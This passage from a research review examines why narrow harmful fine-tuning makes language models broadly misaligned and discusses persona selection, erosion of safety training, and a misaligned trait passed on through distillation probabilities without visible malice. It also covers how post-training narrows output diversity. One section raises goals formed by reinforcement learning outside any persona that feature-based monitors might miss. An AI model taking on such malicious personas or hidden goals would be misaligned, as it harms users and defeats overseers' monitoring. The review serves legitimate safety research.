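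This experiment intervened on pretraining, so it supports the claim that earlier exposure can make the effects of later fine-tuning spread more widely. It doesn't test the effect of villains in pretraining text, because neither answer was harmful and the artificial world contained no characters. Even the smallest share of misaligned data, about a third, is far larger than the share of villainous text in an ordinary pretraining corpus.

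### Forgetting how to be an assistant

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes a simpler explanation, stated in its full title, that narrow fine-tuning "erodes safety alignment". On this view, harmful training undoes safety training more than it selects a malicious character, and behaviour from pretraining returns.

Several results fit this view. In Vetter and colleagues' models, features for refusal and for being an assistant grew weaker, and strengthening them again removed most of the misalignment. In Llama, a single feature for claims about being an assistant cut it from 23% to under 2%. Recovery is also easy. Askin and colleagues took models misaligned on one kind of request and trained them on good answers to another. Almost any good answers brought misalignment close to zero, as if the safe behaviour had still been there and needed only a reminder. (Other post-trained abilities can likewise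 survive inside a model that no longer shows them.)

But forgetting alone doesn't explain why training on good medical answers leaves a model safe and the same amount of training on bad ones doesn't. A model that had merely lost its safety training should behave like its base model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared base and misaligned models question by question. On larger sets of questions, the two models' harmlessness scores had an average correlation of about 0.3, so one accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in the other, and the average scores usually differed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also cite a finding by Betley and colleagues that something like emergent misalignment can arise in a pretrained model, which has no safety training to forget.

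The two explanations are compatible, because weakening the Assistant and strengthening competing characters both make a bad character more likely. Intervening on either could restore good behaviour.

### Characters that lose their nuance

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) suggest that harmful fine-tuning may damage the mechanisms a model uses to simulate characters, as well as changing which character it plays. They tested four large models before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on insecure code, and after fine-tuning on secure code. Each version answered a morality questionnaire while playing each of 100 characters, with every question asked ten times.

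After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o's characters gave more extreme answers. They chose one of the two ends of the six-point scale 73% of the time, compared with 48% after secure code and 19% before fine-tuning. Their answers also became less consistent. When GPT-4o answered the same question repeatedly as the same character, its answers differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and question after insecure code, in 2 after secure code and in none before fine-tuning. The models did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, so they had not become worse at everything.

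After fine-tuning on insecure code, Qwen3-235B's internal states for 1,000 different characters also varied along fewer directions, mostly in the last layers. But the characters' average answers to the questionnaire moved further apart, by 70% across the four models, so the characters seem to have become more exaggerated rather than merging into one.

Much of the damage comes from fine-tuning in general. The consistency of repeated answers fell by 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. A model whose characters are crude isn't necessarily malicious, so the collapse alone can't explain why the answers turn harmful. Costa and Vicente say the collapse may happen alongside the selection of a darker character.

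### Learning the easy solution

A third group of explanations is based on shared weights rather than characters. Training adjusts weights that the model uses for many purposes, so the easiest adjustment that produces bad answers in one area may produce them elsewhere too. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that misalignment generally increased as a model's error on its narrow training data fell. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several patterns of rising and falling learning rates, looking for a model that learned the narrow behaviour without the broad misalignment. No pattern produced a clearly better-behaved model at a similar training error.

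This explains why comparisons between datasets can mislead, since one set of harmful examples may cause more misalignment than another only because the model learned it more thoroughly. It doesn't explain why the broad solution is so easy to reach. One possible reason is that the model already has a structure for bad characters.

The way misbehaviour spreads is some evidence against the persona account. Askin and colleagues combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four kinds of request (advice, tutoring, criticism and summaries), trained models on bad answers to one combination and tested them on all twelve. Misbehaviour carried over easily to new subjects but less well to new kinds of request. For instance, a model trained to give bad tutoring in medicine tended to tutor badly in other subjects too, but was less affected when asked for criticism.

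Misalignment spreads to some kinds of request more than others, whereas a malicious character should misbehave on all of them. Part of the explanation is opportunity, because summarising a passage leaves less room for coherent harm than advising someone on their savings. Prompts that an AI judge rated as leaving more room did produce more misalignment. But misalignment was also uneven in the artificial world, where every task had a misaligned answer available. How far it spreads seems to depend on which computations two requests share, as well as on what the training implies about the speaker.

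Broad misalignment can also arise without harmful training text. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers to harmless prompts, and a teacher model assigns a probability to each token. Askin and colleagues used misaligned teachers to train an aligned Llama 3.1 8B this way, and its average misalignment rate rose from about 7% to 67%. Removing harmful answers before they could affect training didn't reduce the effect. The remaining answers showed little sign of malice, so the teacher's probabilities must have carried the trait. This differs from fine-tuning on bad code, but it shows that a model's character can change without visible evidence in the text.

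### Goals that belong to no character

Marks and colleagues are confident that personas explain an important part of how current assistants behave, but they leave open whether personas explain all of it. At one extreme, the model is like a neutral computer running a simulation, and any goals belong to the simulated characters. At the other, the model has its own goals and the Assistant is a mask. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters for a purpose such as keeping users engaged, even though no single character has that aim.

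Their main reason to expect goals to stay within characters is that adapting an existing character is easier than building a new source of goals. After pretraining, a model can already simulate people who pursue goals in all kinds of circumstances, and most post-training consists of conversations that a helpful person could plausibly have. They compare this to evolution, which reshaped the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers instead of growing new limbs.

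Reinforcement learning gives a reason to doubt the theory of Marks and colleagues. AlphaZero taught itself chess, which shows that reward can create goal-directed behaviour where there was no character to select. Heavier reinforcement learning on language models would offer more opportunity for this, especially on tasks unlike anything people write about. Marks and colleagues' intuition is that their theory did not become worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they consider it plausible that the theory will become much less useful.

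One of their experiments shows that post-training also affects text outside the Assistant's turns. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a harmless probability question and a request to help poison a city's water. The model completed the message with the result that led to the harmless question 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. The experiment doesn't establish whether the preference belongs to the Assistant and affects the rest of the text, or belongs to something that controls the whole conversation.

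The difference would matter to a developer who monitors a model's internal states. Features like those in GPT-4o and Gemma could reveal that the Assistant had turned malicious, because the model learned to represent malice in characters during pretraining. But if reinforcement learning had created a goal outside any character, that goal might not activate those features.

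## Loss of variety in answers

Post-training narrows the variety of a model's answers more clearly than it narrows anything else. If you ask a base model and the assistant made from it the same question 16 times each, the base model's answers usually differ more. Researchers disagree about how much of the lost variety was worth keeping, and about whether the missing answers are gone or only harder to elicit.

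### What counts as a different answer

Suppose a user asks, "Should our town close its high street to cars?" and a model replies, "Yes, closing the street would make it safer for shoppers." The table compares this reply with three alternatives.

| Other reply | Wording | Meaning | Logic | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Absolutely. Pedestrians face less danger once traffic goes elsewhere." | Different | Similar | Each roughly implies the other | Same |
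| "No, closing the street would make it more dangerous for shoppers." | Nearly the same | Same topic, so probably scored as similar | Contradiction | Opposite |
| "Yes, closing the street would bring its cafés more customers." | Partly the same | Somewhat different | Neither implies nor contradicts the other | Same |

To measure variety of wording, researchers count the distinct runs of one to five tokens in a set of answers and adjust for length. For meaning, they use a second model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, and calculate

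variety of meaning = 1 − average cosine similarity between pairs of answers.

The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. For 16 answers, it ranges from 1 if they are all alike to 16 if they have nothing in common. To measure logical differences, a classifier judges whether sentences from two answers imply or contradict each other. The resulting score is near 0 when the answers imply one another, near 1 when they are unrelated, and above 1 when contradictions outweigh implications. None of these measures shows which viewpoints are missing, so a person or another model has to sort the answers by the position they take to find out.

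### Early evidence from summaries

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence. It compares SFT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the answers. Versions of LLaMA 7B were trained to summarise Reddit posts, then also tested on news articles, with GPT-4 as the judge. The RLHF version wrote better summaries of both, but its quality dropped about as much as the SFT version's between Reddit posts and news. RLHF had a clearer advantage in generalisation in models trained to follow general instructions, when the test prompts contained several steps that built on each other.

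The gain came with a loss of variety. Across 16 summaries of each post, the RLHF model varied much less in wording and meaning than the SFT model, though the two did not differ meaningfully on the logical measure. Kirk and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty for moving away from the SFT model, which should have protected variety but reduced it further.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 follow-up, found that SFT and reward-based training affect the variety of a model's next-token predictions differently from the variety of its complete outputs, so the results depend on which of the two researchers measure.

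### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) give the most detailed account of when variety disappears, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, on 15 tasks ranging from programming to fiction. The checkpoints come from three training routes. The Think route starts with SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct route uses answers from more sources, without written reasoning. Both continue with DPO and reinforcement learning, while RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The researchers removed the written reasoning before measuring anything, so the results concern only final answers.

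The table shows the change in variety of meaning at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct row is easy to misread because Instruct's SFT starts from the Think SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. Variety had already fallen to 38% at that checkpoint. Instruct's SFT raised it to 62%, and DPO then cut it to 39%. DPO is therefore the only stage specific to the Instruct route that removed much variety. In one set of news summaries, for example, variety of meaning was 0.451 in the base model, 0.282 after Instruct's SFT and 0.083 after DPO.

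Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the routes to the training data, since two related teachers write similar answers and a larger group writes more varied ones. This is plausible, but they did not change the data while holding everything else fixed, so some of Instruct's recovery could come from retraining a model that had already lost variety. The choice of data also seems to have affected how variety changed during training more than how much remained at the end, because both routes ended with about a third of the original variety.

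The answers mostly lost variety in meaning. The effective number of different answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, while variety of wording stayed level or rose. In the Think model's stories, the wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Some of the rise in wording may be because the base model repeats itself within a story, which lowers its score. Logical variety fell less than variety of meaning. On contested topics, contradictions still outweighed implications among the Think model's answers, but they no longer did among the Instruct model's. The researchers can't tell whether the Think model's contradictions reflect a real range of positions or incoherence.

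The size of the loss also depended on the task. The Think model lost 78% of its variety of meaning on the contested topics. Think's SFT removed 64% of the base model's variety on the easy mathematics problems of GSM8K and 46% on harder geometry problems. In the Instruct model, reinforcement learning reduced variety the most on GSM8K, by 37 points.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning, and report that this restored no variety on any task, but their figures for summaries contradict this. In summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model's variety of meaning doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Removing the reasoning made some of the news summaries much worse, so the extra variety may come largely from bad summaries. On contested topics, where the loss matters more, variety hardly changed (0.091 to 0.102). This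 fits their conclusion that the loss lies in the weights rather than in the format.

### Fewer errors or fewer alternatives?

Post-training is meant to narrow a model's answers in part by removing wrong ones. On GSM8K, the base model is right on 56% of first attempts and the Think model on 93%. Making fewer mistakes can lower a model's variety score, because many different mistakes count as variety. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement using only correct answers. If the loss of variety came entirely from removing errors, it should disappear in this second measurement.

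On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss in variety remained when only correct answers were counted. The figure was 57% to 64% in mathematics and 38% on one set of programming problems. It was less than 10% on HumanEval, another programming set, but that figure comes from a similarity measure designed for ordinary text. Some tasks therefore support the concern about lost variety, while others support the view that the loss is only quality control.

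Narrowing makes repeated attempts less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4. Even so, the base model's majority vote was less accurate than a single answer from the Think model. The drawback is clearer on HumanEval, where the Think model solved more problems than the Instruct model on the first attempt (88% to 81%) but fewer within 16 attempts (96% to 98%).

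When a task has no correct answer, whether higher quality makes up for less variety depends on the reader. An AI judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. This is an improvement for someone who wants one story, but may not be for a teacher whose whole class uses the same prompt.

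### Asking for the missing view

A model might favour one view by default but still argue for another on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, call the narrowing of unprompted answers "default collapse" and the ability to adopt a requested view "steerability". They tested both with everyday decisions that have two reasonable answers expressing opposite values, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to choose one side of one value every time, and used questions about work and family only in the tests.

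Early in the first pass through the SFT data, the models were already choosing the trained side by default on nearly all new questions. They could still answer from the other side when told to, but this steerability declined as training continued. DPO and RLHF had the same two effects, and a weaker penalty for diverging from the starting model reduced steerability further. The models' free-form answers also shifted, although training had used only multiple-choice questions. Some checkpoints that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, but further training weakened this ability too.

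Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models were unable to follow the instruction or were refusing to. They described one side's values and asked which of the two answers expressed them, without asking the model to adopt that side. The models' ability to recognise the right answer declined about as fast as their steerability, and steering rarely worked on questions where the model failed to recognise the right answer. They conclude that refusal explains only a small share of the failures.

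In the final Llama checkpoints, recognition and steerability were both near zero. A few training updates on recognition questions alone restored both to more than 90% on new questions, and the models largely kept their trained default.

A question counted as recognised only if the model was right about both sides, so a model that had forgotten what the values mean and guessed at random would still succeed about a quarter of the time. To score near zero, a model has to give the same answer whichever side the prompt describes. The models had probably learned to give the trained answer to any question in this form, much as the card-playing models kept applying an old rule. A few updates could make a model use the description again, but are unlikely to teach it a value from scratch. However, the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so the repair might not extend to cases where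 people reveal their views less explicitly.

This training was also more one-sided than ordinary post-training, which combines many aims. But Dierking and colleagues cite an earlier study in which released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across many tasks, so some loss seems to occur in practice.

### Why equal rewards don't protect both answers

Reinforcement learning can make a model drop one of two answers even when both earn the same reward. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on a request for a random number that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned the full reward if the format was right. All but one of the ordinary training runs ended with a model that gave only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred.

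Suppose the starting model answers "1" 30% of the time and "2" 10% of the time, and the other 60% of its answers are unusable. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the reweighting formula multiplies the probabilities of "1" and "2" by the same factor, because they are equally good answers and get the same reward. Once the unusable answers have almost disappeared, "1" has 75% and "2" has 25%. The ratio stays at three to one however weak the penalty is. If the ratio had started at a thousand to one, "2" would still be about that rare after training.

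Small differences in reward matter far more. With a penalty weight β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, an answer that earns 0.1 more reward than another becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely if both started out equally likely. They argue that a narrow range of answers therefore often maximises the objective, so even perfect training would produce one. They also show that replacing the usual penalty, reverse KL divergence, with forward KL divergence doesn't reliably prevent this, although many researchers expected it to preserve variety.

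This explains why the preferred answer stays ahead, but a ratio of three to one isn't a complete collapse. Nor does it explain why any run would settle on 2. For that we need to look at how training gets to the solution. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study an idealised model with one adjustable score per answer and no penalty. When training simply maximises the average reward,

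rate of change of ln(p₁ / p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂,

where p is an answer's probability and a, its advantage, is its reward minus the current average reward. In the example the average is 0.4, so "1" and "2" both have an advantage of 0.6. But the model gives "1" three times as often, so training strengthens it more, and the right-hand side is 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.12. If we follow the equation forward, "1" has 80% and "2" has 10% by the time unusable answers have fallen to 10%. When unusable answers reach 1%, "1" has 95% and "2" only 4%.

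The drift slows as errors disappear. If the model had given only "1" and "2" from the start, neither would have beaten the average and the ratio wouldn't have moved. In this example, collapse becomes complete only after unlimited training, although Sinha and colleagues call it inevitable. A penalty for moving away from the starting model would pull the ratio back towards three to one, though only weakly when β is small. In real training, chance can put "2" ahead early, and the same feedback would then favour it.

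Training can also favour an answer because there are more ways to reach it. In a small grid world, Sinha and colleagues gave two destinations the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only seven to the other. A policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training but ended up going almost exclusively to the one with 35 paths. A language model might similarly favour a solution because it can be written in more ways.

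*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues the opposite, that a penalty makes collapse impossible. Its proof rests on the same formula, which never reduces a probability to exactly zero, but an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice. The 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* describes the probability as concentrated, where the original called the distributions unimodal, or single-peaked. The penalty still helps, because without one the objective itself leads to a degenerate distribution, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

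These theories explain only part of the observed loss. The largest loss in Olmo 3 came from SFT, which uses no rewards. RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety even though reinforcement learning was its only post-training, but its runs may have been too short for the feedback to build up. Researchers have proposed other causes within reinforcement learning. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists biases from the model's architecture and the way common algorithms clip large updates, and proposes another, random variation that accumulates over long training.

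### Rewarding the rarer answer

If popularity causes the problem, training can correct for it. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the share of attempts in the group that give the same answer. If six of eight attempts give "1" and two give "2", each "1" earns 1.33 and each "2" earns 4. On three kinds of puzzle with many valid solutions, this raised the share of solutions that the model found from 16% to 44%, from 32% to 90% and from 10% to 61%. The method needs a way to decide when two attempts give the same answer, which is easy for numbers and hard for essays. Its estimates of each answer's frequency also become noisy when there are many possible answers.

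GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of a good but unlikely answer just enough to cancel its initial disadvantage. In the example, "2" would receive an extra β × ln 3, and the best solution would then give both numbers equal probability. Many of their runs on the number task ended near an even split. On creative questions, their best version produced 4.6 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, compared with 4.0 for both the starting model and ordinary GRPO. But its score for variety of meaning was 0.193, the same as after GRPO and below the starting model's 0.220.

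Remedies for lost variety can easily increase variety in wording rather than in solutions. According to *PRISM* (2026), recent methods reward rare outcomes, add bonuses for diversity or encourage exploration by counting what the model has already tried. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) notes that several methods for mathematics base their bonuses on likelihood, token overlap or embedding distance. A model could receive such a bonus by rewording a single solution.

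For SFT, Karouzos and colleagues recommend collecting examples from more than two teachers, although their results suggest this may only delay the loss of variety.

Dierking and colleagues target viewpoints directly. A developer chooses what share of answers should express each position, an AI judge classifies the model's answers, and training penalises departures from the chosen shares. In theory, this changes only how often each viewpoint appears, not which answers are best within it. In two preliminary experiments, a Llama model moved towards the rewarded side of one value while its answers on another value came closer to the chosen shares. But the practical version pools answers across many prompts, so a model could meet a half-and-half target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. A user who asked about the high street would then still get the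 same view every time.
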